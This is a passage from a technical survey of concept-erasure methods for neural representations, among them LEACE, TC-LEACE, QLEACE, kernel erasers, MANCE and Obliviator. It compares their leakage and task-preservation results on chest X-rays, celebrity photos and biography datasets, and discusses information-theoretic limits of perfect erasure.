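Even if Z and diagnosis are not associated, LEACE does not guarantee that Z is hidden within each diagnosis. If half the patients in each group had a collapsed lung, a tube could raise a number by 1 for patients with a collapsed lung and lower it by 1 for the rest. The two effects would cancel in the overall averages, so LEACE would not remove them.

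The forced shift also makes the diagnosis harder. Before erasure, the first number was 2 higher for patients with a collapsed lung than for those without one. Afterwards, it was only 1 higher for patients with both a collapsed lung and a tube than for patients with neither, and these are the two largest groups.

### Erasing within each task label

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) presents SPLINCE, an eraser designed to limit the damage to the task. It removes the covariance with the concept and leaves the covariance with the task label unchanged. In the earlier example with x₁ = S + N and x₂ = N, LEACE turned (x₁, x₂) into (x₂, x₂). Suppose x₁ and x₂ have covariances of 0.3 and 0.2 with a task. LEACE would change the first to 0.2, but SPLINCE would output (1.5·x₂, x₂), which keeps both. If x₂ had no covariance with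 the task, no such output would exist.

Both results contain only x₂, so a linear classifier retrained without a penalty on large weights makes the same predictions from either. SPLINCE can therefore help someone who keeps an existing classifier or whose training penalises large weights. The theorem by He and colleagues still applies to SPLINCE, because it is designed to keep the linear task signal.

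He and colleagues propose Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which gives up the global guarantee instead. It removes the directions in which Z varies among inputs that share the same task label. If W and Z are both yes-or-no labels, there are at most two such directions. In the (2W, Z) example, patients with the same diagnosis differ only along (0, 1), so TC-LEACE removes that direction and leaves only the information in 2W. A reader can still guess Z from the diagnosis but learns nothing more about it. Fitting the eraser requires both labels for each patient, but it can then be applied to new vectors without labels.

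He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. Of these, 3,196 showed a collapsed lung, 1,423 showed a chest tube and 1,253 showed both, so β was about 0.77. They computed the vectors with RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. The scores below are AUROCs, where 0.5 is guessing. In every row but the last, the attacker is either a linear model or a small neural network, whichever did better in validation.

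| | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Chest tube, same diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

Most of the performance loss from LEACE was in the linear classifier, and 73% of that loss came from comparisons between patients with and without a tube. After LEACE, treated collapsed lungs were harder to detect than untreated ones, as expected from the example. TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the loss, with almost the same leakage as LEACE among patients with the same diagnosis.

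Testing on all patients together would be misleading about both methods. After LEACE, the attacker predicted chest tubes with an AUROC of 0.804 across all patients, below the 0.886 achieved using the diagnosis alone. But it still scored 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis, so the vectors contained information about treatment beyond the diagnosis. TC-LEACE looks worse than LEACE across all patients because it deliberately keeps the association between diagnosis and treatment. It is therefore unsuitable if the hospital also wants to hide what the diagnosis implies.

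Most of the remaining leakage does not come from the conflict in the theorem, which concerns only linear scores. The linear attacker's score of 0.606 is much closer to guessing than 0.771, and sampling error accounts for part of the gap that remains. When He and colleagues fitted LEACE to the vectors being released, a linear attacker scored 0.564 among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among those with one. TC-LEACE lowered these scores to 0.502 and 0.483. The conflict therefore has a small effect here, and a nonlinear attacker is the larger problem for both methods.

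The same pattern appears in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "wearing earrings". He et al. tested 85 pairs of labels on vectors from four image models. After LEACE, attackers who knew the task label reached an average AUROC of 0.860 to 0.900, depending on the model, and kept at least 91.5% of their original advantage over guessing. For CLIP, one of the four models, a linear attacker reached only 0.579, or 0.619 on the one-third of pairs whose labels were most strongly associated.

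TC-LEACE helped mainly with those strongly associated pairs, where it avoided about two thirds of the linear classifier's loss on comparisons across groups. For the third of pairs with the weakest association, it did slightly worse than LEACE. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

Another method, post-hoc orthogonalisation, made leakage within a diagnosis worse. Much like Oracle LEACE, it uses each patient's own Z label to subtract the average difference between the groups. On the X-rays, it raised a neural network's AUROC among patients with the same diagnosis by 0.066 to 0.142 over the original vectors, depending on the image model. A representation that consists only of 2W shows how this can happen. It reveals nothing about Z beyond what the diagnosis does, but its average is 1 higher for patients with a tube. Subtracting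 1 for each of those patients produces 2W − Z, which reveals Z exactly to anyone who knows W.

### The averages on new data

LEACE equalises the class averages only in the sample used to fit it. Suppose the true gap between two classes is (2, 0), but the gap in the sample is (2, 0.1). Projecting out the estimated direction leaves a gap of about 0.1 on new data, almost all in the second coordinate. If the concept were stronger, with a true gap of (20, 0) and an estimate of (20, 0.1), the remaining gap would still be about 0.1, because it comes from the error in the estimate.

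He and colleagues give an approximate formula for its size. If the representation has d dimensions and the eraser was fitted on n examples, a fraction p of which have the concept, the squared gap that remains after whitening is about

(d − 1)/(n·p(1 − p)).

For normally distributed classes, the linear score that points along this gap has an AUROC of Φ(√((d − 1)/(2n·p(1 − p)))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 768 dimensions and equally common classes, this is about 0.65 for 10,000 examples and 0.55 for 100,000. A real attacker would usually do worse, because they have to estimate the leftover direction from their own labelled examples. Rare concepts are harder to erase, since p(1 − p) is small. TC-LEACE makes this problem worse because it needs an estimate for each task label. In the X-ray study, it was fitted with only about 100 patients who had a tube but no collapsed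 lung. A linear attacker did better against TC-LEACE than against LEACE in that group (0.651 compared with 0.608).

The usual check is to train a probe on the erased vectors and test it on held-out examples. This works only if the probe's training data were not used to fit the eraser. Logistic regression trained on the sample used to fit LEACE gives every input the same score, so its AUROC will be 0.5 on any test set, however much information about the concept remains in the vectors. He et al. therefore fitted the eraser on one group of people, trained the attackers on a second and tested them on a third.

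If a probe trained this way beats guessing by more than chance would explain, the concept is readable on new data. On CelebA, linear probes reached 0.538 to 0.554, so LEACE's guarantee almost held. A probe's failure is weaker evidence, because a probe with more training examples might find the leftover direction. It is also weak evidence that other kinds of classifier would fail. On the same CelebA vectors, a small neural network reached 0.863 to 0.903.

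A larger sample reduces sampling error but not the difference between populations. An eraser fitted on a million X-rays from one hospital may still leave a gap at a second hospital that treats sicker patients or uses different scanners, and a probe tested only at the first would not detect it. Someone who chose the inputs deliberately could make the gap wider still.

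## Nonlinear probes that recover an erased concept

After linear erasure, the two earlier points with Z = 0 lie at −1 and 1 on the second axis, and the two with Z = 1 lie at −3 and 3. Both classes have the same average, so linear guardedness holds exactly. But the rule "Z = 1 if the absolute value of x₂ is above 2" classifies all four points correctly.

A neural network with two hidden units can compute this rule and so read Z perfectly. Each unit is a ReLU, which outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The sum ReLU(x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₂ − 2) equals 0 when x₂ is −1 or 1, and equals 1 when x₂ is −3 or 3. Anyone who receives the vectors can train a network with hundreds of hidden units.

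### What equal averages leave behind

Classes with equal averages can still differ in how spread out the numbers are or how they are correlated. On the erased points, x₂ is more spread out for Z = 1. In the earlier example with four labels, each number taken alone is −1 or 1 equally often in both classes. But the two numbers have the same sign when Z = 1 and opposite signs when Z = 0, so their product identifies Z.

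An eraser that also matched the classes' covariance matrices would fix both examples. Quirke and Belrose derived one, QLEACE, that does this with the smallest possible mean squared change. The standard deviation of x₂ is 1 when Z = 0 and 3 when Z = 1. QLEACE brings both to 2 by doubling x₂ in the first class and multiplying it by two thirds in the second. All the points then lie at −2 or 2, equally often in each class, so no probe of any kind can recover Z.

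This worked completely only because the two classes had the same shape. Here are two classes that do not:

| | Z = 0 | Z = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Values of x | −1 or 1, half each | 0 (three quarters), −2 or 2 (an eighth each) |
| Average of x | 0 | 0 |
| Average of x² | 1 | 1 |
| Average of x³ | 0 | 0 |
| Average of x⁴ | 1 | 4 |

QLEACE would not change these data, because the means and variances already match. Even a cubic predictor cannot achieve a lower convex loss than a constant guess. But the rule "Z = 0 if the absolute value is 1" is always correct.

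One could also match third and fourth moments, but the number of quantities to estimate grows quickly. A vector of 768 numbers has 295,296 variances and covariances, and about 76 million distinct third moments. Avitan and colleagues stop at second moments because they consider higher ones too unstable to estimate from about 7,000 examples.

QLEACE also requires Z for every input it edits. On the four points, Z determines whether to stretch or shrink x₂, so QLEACE cannot edit new inputs without labels. Treating the classes differently can also add information about Z. Pixel values run from 0 to 255 whatever the picture shows. If QLEACE stretches one class and shrinks another, a value too extreme for the shrunken class must come from the stretched one.

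Quirke and Belrose saw signs of this when they erased the class label from sets of images and then trained new classifiers on the edited images. They measured how hard the class was to learn by the area under the learning curve, where a higher score means slower learning. On normalised images from CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, a simple feedforward network scored 7.14 without erasure, 8.49 after LEACE and 11.41 after QLEACE. ConvNeXt V2, a modern image network, scored 5.09 without erasure, 5.20 after LEACE and 1.67 after QLEACE, so QLEACE made the class much easier for it to learn.

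This network and another modern one, Swin, at first learned more slowly after QLEACE than after LEACE. After about 16 passes through the data, their loss dropped sharply and ended lower than on unedited images. Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring. They also tried a version that treats every input alike, so it cannot add information about the class. It leaves some of the covariance differences in place. In most cases it slowed learning less than LEACE alone did, even though it begins by applying LEACE.

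*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) tries to make the classes' whole distributions indistinguishable, rather than matching only a list of moments. That is the right goal if whatever reads the representations may be nonlinear, but a finite sample cannot confirm that an eraser has achieved it. Most of the evidence on nonlinear erasure therefore comes from training probes and seeing what they recover.

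### An adversary at chance, and a new classifier above it

After BERT was trained against a gender classifier, as described earlier, a new classifier could still predict gender. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, had already found this failure with tweets. A recurrent network turned each tweet into a vector, and one classifier used the vector to predict sentiment. Another classifier, the adversary, was trained to predict the author's race from the same vector, while the network was trained to make it fail. The race labels were inferred automatically from location and wording, so they are closer to dialect labels. The data were balanced, so guessing would score 50%.

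After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier on its vectors, with the same architecture as the adversary. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training. The pattern was the same for a second task, predicting whether a tweet had mentioned another user:

| Task and attribute | New classifier, no adversarial training | New classifier, after adversarial training |
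|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

In every row, the adversary itself had ended up close to 50%.

An adversary could score 50% even though the vector still contains the information. Suppose the vector is a single number, 1 for one group and −1 for the other, and the adversary has learned to predict the first group when the number is positive. The network can defeat it by flipping the sign. As the adversary keeps adapting and the network keeps flipping the sign, the adversary averages about 50%. A new classifier trained on the frozen network would be right every time.

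Elazar and Goldberg do not establish that this is what happened, and they call the gap surprising. They tested another explanation, that the network had removed race information only from its representations of the tweets it was trained on. New classifiers trained on 90% of those tweets and tested on the rest still identified race 62.2% of the time in the sentiment task, so race information remained in the representations of the training tweets too.

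Stronger adversaries helped only somewhat. Using five adversaries at once lowered the new classifier's accuracy on race to 54.8%, but sentiment accuracy fell from 67.4% without an adversary to 63.8%. With ten, the network could not learn the sentiment task. Larger adversaries and heavier penalties reduced leakage in some settings and increased it in others.

Part of this evidence looked weaker a year later. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, which Elazar co-wrote, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers for age and gender on the same collection of tweets and tested them on other people's writing. After adversarial training, accuracy was between 53% and 54% for new authors from the same collection, and mostly between 48% and 53% on tweets, blogs, reviews and social media posts from other collections. Even without adversarial training,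 accuracy on age fell from 67.9% to about 51% or less on other collections. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had relied on patterns peculiar to one sample.

They did not retest race, where the original effect was largest. Their test also measures only whether a classifier trained on one collection works on another. Someone with labelled blogs could train on blogs and might find patterns that do not occur in tweets. Still, a claim that a concept leaks should be tested on new people as well as with a new classifier.

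### Why another kernel sees something else

Kernels offer a more systematic way to go beyond linear erasure. A kernel is a function of two vectors that equals the dot product of two longer lists of features, one computed from each vector. For single numbers x and y, the kernel (xy + 1)² is the dot product of (x², √2·x, 1) and (y², √2·y, 1). A method that uses only dot products can therefore take squares into account without listing them. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) rewrote the R-LACE game with kernels, so that the eraser removes a direction from the feature space instead of from the original vector.

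In the four-point example, the average of x₂² differs between the classes, so the eraser has to remove the square. If it replaces the square with the constant 5, the feature √2·x₂ is still about ±1.4 for Z = 0 and ±4.2 for Z = 1, so a probe that squares this feature can recover Z. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) makes the general point that such erasers protect only against probes that are linear in the chosen feature space.

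The erased features don't belong to any actual vector, because no number equals 1 and has a square of 5. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to produce vectors whose features come close to the erased ones, and ran their tests on those vectors.

They erased gender from word vectors labelled as male-leaning or female-leaning. Before erasure, classifiers with every kernel were more than 99% accurate. Afterwards, accuracy depended on whether the reader used the eraser's own kernel:

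| Eraser's kernel | Reader: same kernel, same settings | Reader: polynomial, other settings | Reader: Gaussian, other settings | Reader: linear | Reader: small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 96% | 55% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 98% | 96% | 59% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 96% | 61% | 97% |
| Linear | 54% | 98% | 96% | 54% | 97% |

The last row shows that the linear eraser did as well as the others against every nonlinear probe shown here that did not share the eraser's kernel and settings. Combining several kernels didn't help either, and the small network, which has a single hidden layer, was still 97% accurate.

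The kernel determines which features must have equal averages. The only feature of the kernel (xy)² is the square. In case A from the start, the average square is 5 for both women and men, so an eraser built on this kernel would remove nothing, even though the sign reveals everyone's gender. In case B, this eraser would find something to remove, but a linear eraser would not. The kernel (xy + 1)² covers both the value and its square but not the fourth power, which separated the two classes that QLEACE would leave unchanged.

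This is probably not the whole explanation, because a probe using the Laplace kernel still scored 75% against an eraser built for that kernel. The features and the mapping back to ordinary vectors are both approximations, which may cause some of the failures.

The edit did little damage. Similarities between word vectors matched human ratings almost as well as before (a correlation of 0.387 to 0.396, down from 0.400). With a Gaussian kernel, accuracy at predicting professions from BERT's vectors for biographies fell from 76.9% to 74.2%. But gender could still be predicted from the word vectors with 97% accuracy, so preserving their similarities is not much of an achievement.

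### MANCE: following a probe without leaving natural vectors

In July 2026, Avitan and colleagues published the broadest test so far of what erasers leave behind, along with their own method, MANCE. They erased three concepts from the middle-layer vectors of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, for a total of 39 settings. The concepts were sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), gender in the biographies dataset, and the safety of a response. Each concept has a control task that the edit should not harm, such as predicting profession when the target is gender.

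MANCE edits the vectors over 60 rounds:

1. Train a nonlinear probe to predict the concept from the current vectors. To save time, MANCE does this only every eighth round.
2. For each vector, compute the probe's gradient, the direction in which a small change would alter the prediction fastest.
3. Find the vector's nearest neighbours among the original, unedited vectors, and the main directions in which those neighbours differ. Keep only the part of the gradient that lies along these directions, with more weight on those that vary more.
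4. Push down the vector's component along the result, moving the vector by at most a tenth of its average distance to the neighbours.

Suppose a vector is (3, 1), and its neighbours all have a first number of 3 but differ in the second. If the gradient points along (0.6, 0.8), MANCE drops the 0.6 and changes only the second number. With neighbours at an average distance of 2, the vector moves to (3, 0.8). Following the full gradient would also have changed the first number, producing a vector unlike those the model computes for real text. Avitan and colleagues hypothesize that edits which stay close to natural vectors do less damage to everything else.

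The variant MANCE+ applies LEACE first. MANCE++ also deletes the two directions in which the classes' variances differ most. Unlike QLEACE, this deletion doesn't need labels for new inputs, but it is cruder. On the four erased points, it would delete x₂, the only coordinate left.

After each edit, the researchers trained a new two-layer probe. Leakage is its accuracy on test examples minus the share of the most common class. They set four surgicality budgets, which allow accuracy on the control task to fall by at most 1, 3, 5 or 10 percentage points. If a method produces a series of edits, they report the one with the least leakage within the budget. A method covers a setting if at least one of its edits stays within the budget, and the averages include only covered settings. Each cell gives the average leakage in points, then the number of covered settings where leakage was at most half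 a point either way:

| | Budget 1 | Budget 3 | Budget 5 | Budget 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (5 of 38) | 18.6 (5 of 39) | 18.6 (5 of 39) | 18.6 (5 of 39) |
| INLP | 14.1 (7 of 38) | 13.8 (7 of 39) | 13.7 (8 of 39) | 13.6 (8 of 39) |
| LEACE, then variance step | 9.6 (12 of 30) | 8.9 (16 of 38) | 8.9 (16 of 38) | 8.9 (16 of 39) |
| Obliviator | 4.3 (13 of 39) | 4.0 (13 of 39) | 4.0 (13 of 39) | 2.7 (17 of 39) |
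| MANCE | 5.3 (13 of 35) | 2.0 (20 of 39) | 1.8 (24 of 39) | 1.6 (28 of 39) |
| MANCE+ | 1.4 (23 of 38) | 1.0 (25 of 39) | 0.7 (29 of 39) | 0.6 (30 of 39) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (19 of 33) | 0.0 (32 of 37) | 0.0 (34 of 38) | 0.0 (35 of 39) |

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, trains an encoder to reduce the statistical dependence between the vectors and the concept. LEACE and INLP left far more of the concept for the probe to recover, and loosening the budget barely changed their results. At the strictest budget, MANCE+ did better than MANCE++, which lost several settings because its variance step can harm the control task.

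The averages hide large differences between concepts. These are the probe's accuracies, averaged over the 13 models:

| | Most common class | After LEACE | After LEACE and variance step | After MANCE++ (budget 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% | 56.0% |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% | 53.9% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% | 51.2% |

Avitan and colleagues describe sycophancy as already solved by linear methods, which is fair for INLP in most of the models and for LEACE followed by the variance step, but not for LEACE alone. After LEACE and the variance step, the probe did no better than always guessing the most common class in 12 of 13 models. After LEACE alone, it still identified sycophancy in Mistral-7B 92.0% of the time, against 55.1% for that guess. Removing two more directions closed the gap, so LEACE seems to have left a difference in spread along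 very few directions, like x₂ in the four points. Gender and safety were harder to erase, with gaps of 14.8 and 11.5 percentage points remaining after both steps.

### How far to trust a leakage of zero

A method that stays within budget only on easy settings gets a misleadingly low average leakage, so leakage has to be read together with coverage. Avitan and colleagues' tests on celebrity photographs show this most clearly. They erased each of 40 attributes in turn, using the five most closely correlated attributes as controls. At a budget of one point, Obliviator had an average leakage of zero but covered only two of the 40 attributes, while MANCE++ had an average leakage of 0.5 and covered 19. The paper gives inconsistent figures for Obliviator's coverage on text, with 39 of 39 settings in its main comparison and 13 to 19 in another table.

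The evidence for the hypothesis about natural vectors is weaker than the evidence that MANCE lowers leakage. To test the hypothesis, the researchers ran a version that follows the full gradient, and it left 6 to 10 points of leakage. But this version also removes the cap on how far each vector can move and multiplies every step by 29.31, the average multiplier in MANCE++. A multiplier that moves one vector a short distance may move another a long way, so the poor result could come from oversized steps instead of unnatural directions.

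The reported leakage is also likely to be too low. The researchers choose the best round by its leakage on the test examples. With 2,400 of those, an accuracy near 50% has a sampling error of about one point, so choosing the round closest to 50% out of many will tend to give a measured leakage of zero. Their split into training, validation and test data also doesn't set aside separate examples for training the probe, so the probe may miss patterns that survive in new vectors, as linear probes can after LEACE.

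For gender, the probe's accuracy after MANCE++ matches the share of the most common class to three decimal places in most of the models, as it would if the probe predicted that class for every input. There may have been no gender information left to detect, but the probe had only 128 hidden units and 200 training steps, and a larger probe trained for longer might have detected some.

Avitan and colleagues state that their figures are measurements under a fixed probe protocol and do not guarantee that the concept is unrecoverable. Their measuring probe is a small neural network, like the ones MANCE trains against, and the kernel experiments showed that protection against one kind of probe can transfer poorly to another. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, supplement their main classifier with other probes and a permutation test for statistical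 dependence. This makes it harder for a remaining concept to go undetected, though each added test can detect only certain patterns in the data at hand.

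## Full statistical independence as a guarantee

A representation can still encode a concept after probes fail to detect it. Nonlinear guardedness would rule this out, because it requires the erased representation X′ to be statistically independent of the concept Z, so that their mutual information I(X′; Z) = 0.

Independence means that the probability of each value of Z is the same whatever value X′ takes. If 46% of the biographies in a dataset describe women, then 46% of those mapped to any particular X′ do too. The best guess about Z is therefore the same for every input, whether guesses are scored by loss, accuracy or ranking. More labelled examples or computing power cannot change this, and neither can the model's later layers, by the data-processing inequality.

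The guarantee covers only X′. As in the X-ray example, a recipient who also knows the diagnosis may still learn about the treatment, and anyone with the model and the original text can recompute the unedited X.

### The price in bits

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* derives an upper limit on how much of X can survive. The proof starts by splitting the information that X′ carries about X and Z together in two ways:

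I(X′; X) + I(X′; Z | X) = I(X′; Z) + I(X′; X | Z).

The eraser sees only X, so for anyone who already knows X, X′ adds nothing about Z. The second term is therefore zero. Perfect erasure makes the third term zero. What remains is

I(X′; X) = I(X′; X | Z) ≤ H(X | Z),

where H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about X, in bits, that remains once Z is known. The two sides are equal when X′ and Z together determine X.

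For example, the four original points from earlier are (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) with Z = 0, and (1, −3) and (1, 3) with Z = 1. They are equally likely, so X holds 2 bits of information. Knowing Z narrows X to two points, so at most 1 bit can remain after perfect erasure.

| What the eraser keeps | A | B | C | D | Bits about X | Bits about Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ | −1 | 1 | −3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
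| Sign of x₂ | − | + | − | + | 1 | 0 |
| Sign of x₁·x₂ | + | − | − | + | 1 | 0 |

Keeping x₂ is what linear erasure does. Keeping only its sign reaches the limit, because each sign covers one point from each class.

Making a representation X fully independent of a concept Z entails an unavoidable loss of H(X) − H(X | Z) bits. This equals I(X; Z), which can't exceed the entropy of Z, so the loss for a yes-or-no concept is at most one bit, however large the representation. If erasure is imperfect, every bit kept beyond H(X | Z) leaks at least one bit about Z.

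But the number of bits is a poor measure of usefulness. The last two rows of the table both keep 1 bit. A customer who wants to know whether x₂ is positive can tell from the sign of x₂, but the sign of x₁·x₂ gives no information about it unless the customer also knows Z. An eraser can reach the theoretical limit and still leave the representation useless for every task people care about.

### Perfect erasure functions

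*Fundamental Limits* also constructs perfect erasure functions, which are erasers that reach the limit. The construction assumes that X takes finitely many values, that no value occurs in more than one concept group, and that the probability of each value is known. If the groups have the same probabilities on different values, the eraser maps each group one-to-one onto a shared set of outputs, so that each output has the same probability in every group. For example, keeping only the sign of x₂ sends A and C to one output and B and D to the other.

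If the groups differ, the eraser has to be random. One method uses a common output distribution and links each group to it by a minimum-entropy coupling, the joint distribution that adds the least randomness. Finding this coupling is NP-hard, but a greedy algorithm comes within 0.53 bits of the minimum entropy.

Suppose that the values a and b each make up half of one group, that c makes up three quarters of the other and d the rest, and that the groups are equally common. The limit is 0.91 bits. Here are two erasers, both perfectly independent of the group:

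| | a | b | c | d | Bits kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two outputs | 1 | 2 | 1 (⅔) or 2 (⅓) | 2 | 0.66 |
| Three outputs | 1 | 2 or 3 (½ each) | 1 (⅔) or 2 (⅓) | 3 | 0.91 |

The two-output eraser loses information because both c and d in the second group can produce output 2. The three-output eraser, which uses randomness, reaches the limit because anyone who knows the group and the output can work out the original value. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* concludes that the limit can't be reached when the groups are unequal, but this is true only for erasers without randomness.

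These constructions are hard to use because of their other assumptions. If no value of X occurs in two groups, X always determines Z, and the eraser in effect looks up X's group in a table and applies that group's map. This is plausible for word vectors, since a vocabulary is finite, but the table has no entry for a sentence the developer has never seen.

In tests on synthetic three-dimensional data with known distributions, the method reached the limit when the groups matched. INLP and LEACE kept much of the original information but left information about the concept in the representations. Two older nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, hid the concept but lost much of the other information.

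The researchers then erased religion from embeddings of online comments. They call these GPT-4 embeddings and computed them with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which gives 3,072 numbers per comment. Their method leaked much less about religion than the alternatives, and preserved about as much of the original embeddings as the nonlinear alternatives did. Toxicity scores predicted from the erased embeddings also depended less on religion, and prediction error rose only slightly.

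These results are encouraging, but the proof does not cover them. Nobody knows the true distribution of comment embeddings, so the researchers approximated it with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability around each example and adds the bumps up. This method is unreliable in thousands of dimensions. The evidence of erasure is again that a trained classifier could not find much of the concept.

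### A measure that is zero only under independence

Most current methods train an eraser to make some measure of dependence small. Mutual information itself is very hard to estimate from samples, so a common substitute is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). It extends covariance to kernel features. One computes the covariance between every feature of X′ and every feature of Z, and adds up the squares. With n examples, the usual estimate is

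HSIC = trace(K H L H) / n².

K holds the kernel's value for each pair of representations, L holds the same for each pair of labels, and H subtracts averages. With a linear kernel, HSIC only detects differences between class averages. With a Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x − y)²/2σ²), HSIC is zero only if X′ and Z are independent. Kernels with this property are called characteristic.

For the four points after linear erasure, a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 has an average value of 0.534 over pairs from the same class, counting each point paired with itself, and 0.068 over pairs from different classes. HSIC is a quarter of the difference here, or 0.117. With a linear kernel, HSIC is 0. It is also 0 with the Gaussian kernel if the eraser keeps only the sign of x₂.

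However, a small HSIC does not mean that little information is left. With σ = 10 instead of 1, HSIC on the same points falls to 0.0006, although the absolute value of x₂ still determines Z. Dividing every vector by ten has the same effect as widening the kernel, so a network could lower its HSIC just by shrinking its output. The two methods below normalise the vectors to prevent this, but even then a small HSIC does not bound what a reader can recover.

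### Obliviator: erasing in rounds

Obliviator, by Akbari and colleagues, minimises HSIC over many rounds. Each round has two steps:

1. Train a small neural network on the current vectors. Its loss is the HSIC between its output and the concept, minus weighted HSIC terms between its output and the things to preserve, namely the original vectors, this round's input and, if available, the labels of a task.
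2. Among kernel functions of the network's output that have zero covariance with the concept, find those that covary most with the things to preserve. Their values become the next round's input.

Unlike the kernelized erasers discussed earlier, Obliviator applies the kernel to the network's output, so it also penalises nonlinear patterns that appear after the edit.

After each round, the researchers train new probes and measure how well the vectors still work for another task. This gives a curve instead of a single result. In one experiment, they erased race from tweet vectors and measured sentiment accuracy. They also varied how strongly race and sentiment were associated. In the 80% column, 80% of the happy tweets but only 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English.

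| Race accuracy | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

When race and sentiment were not associated, reducing race accuracy to 55% lowered sentiment accuracy by less than one point. With the strongest association, sentiment accuracy fell by almost 15 points. Akbari and colleagues attribute this to the skewed sample giving a biased estimate of HSIC. Another, simpler reason is that if 80% of one group's tweets are happy and 20% of the other's, a classifier that labels equally many tweets happy in both groups can be right at most 70% of the time on those data. Enforcing independence on a skewed sample therefore removes sentiment along with race, even if the two are unrelated elsewhere.

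Removing the last few points of accuracy takes the most time. Removing gender from BERT's vectors for biographies took 483 seconds without profession labels, and lowering the accuracy of gender prediction from 60% to the level of guessing took 324 of those seconds. When the researchers had first fine-tuned BERT to predict professions, going from 63% to guessing took 97% of the time.

Their choice of probes deserves more attention than the method's main results. In one test, they replaced the rounds with a single, deeper network. Neural probes then did no better than guessing, but a support vector machine with a narrow Gaussian kernel was right about 80% of the time. After the researchers compressed the vectors with the second step above, the neural probes reached a similar accuracy. The information had still been in the vectors, and the first neural probes had missed it because they were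 hard to train. The researchers therefore report the best result from ten probes (seven support vector machines and three neural networks). This is better than most practice, but Avitan and colleagues still found some leakage after Obliviator with the probe they used.

### Matching densities with a projection

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* trains an orthogonal projection to match the classes' distributions, with the aim of independence. Training reduces the distance between the classes' average kernel features. For a yes-or-no concept, the square of this distance is proportional to HSIC, so the method has the same goal as Obliviator but uses a much simpler eraser.

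Using only a projection can remove more information than independence requires. On the four points, no projection onto a line makes the two classes' distributions match, so a projection would have to delete everything, while taking the sign of x₂ keeps one bit of information. On BERT's 768-number vectors for biographies, the researchers applied a version of LEACE first and then their projection. With 150 dimensions left, a nonlinear probe identified gender 55.9% of the time, against 53.5% for guessing, and profession accuracy fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. With 50 dimensions left, gender and profession accuracy were both 54.1%.

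### An autoencoder that is told the concept

In October 2026, Simai and colleagues proposed a method whose training objective matches the information bound directly. It works as follows:

1. An encoder turns X into a code of 512 numbers, which serves as X′. It does not see the concept label.
2. A decoder receives the code and the true label Z, and tries to reconstruct X.
3. Both train together to minimise the squared reconstruction error plus a multiple of the HSIC between the code and Z.
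4. After training, the developer uses the code in place of X. New inputs need no labels.

Because the decoder gets Z separately, the code doesn't have to contain it. For the four points, the sign of x₂ would be a perfect code. Given "positive" and Z = 1, the decoder can recover the point (1, 3).

The theorem assumes that X = f(U, Z), where U is all the remaining content, U is independent of Z, and different pairs of U and Z never give the same X. If the decoder reconstructs X exactly and the code is exactly independent of Z, then

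I(X′; X) = H(X | Z) = H(U).

The code therefore reaches the bound, and no other independent code computed from X alone retains more. Simai and colleagues define perfect nonlinear guardedness as independence from the concept combined with maximal retention. The theorem assumes independence and proves maximal retention. It shows that a code that already hides the concept has lost nothing else, but it is not evidence that any particular code hides the concept.

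In experiments on biographies, the method clearly beat Obliviator. This table compares profession accuracy at about the same gender accuracy. Guessing gender would score 53.7%. The ranges for Obliviator cover its versions without and with profession labels. The autoencoder does not use these labels.

| Vectors from | Gender accuracy | Profession, autoencoder | Profession, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
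| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The researchers trained five versions of each method and reported the one with the best trade-off, so typical results may be somewhat worse. LLaMA also stands out because gender can still be predicted from its representations well above chance.

### How close training comes to the theorem

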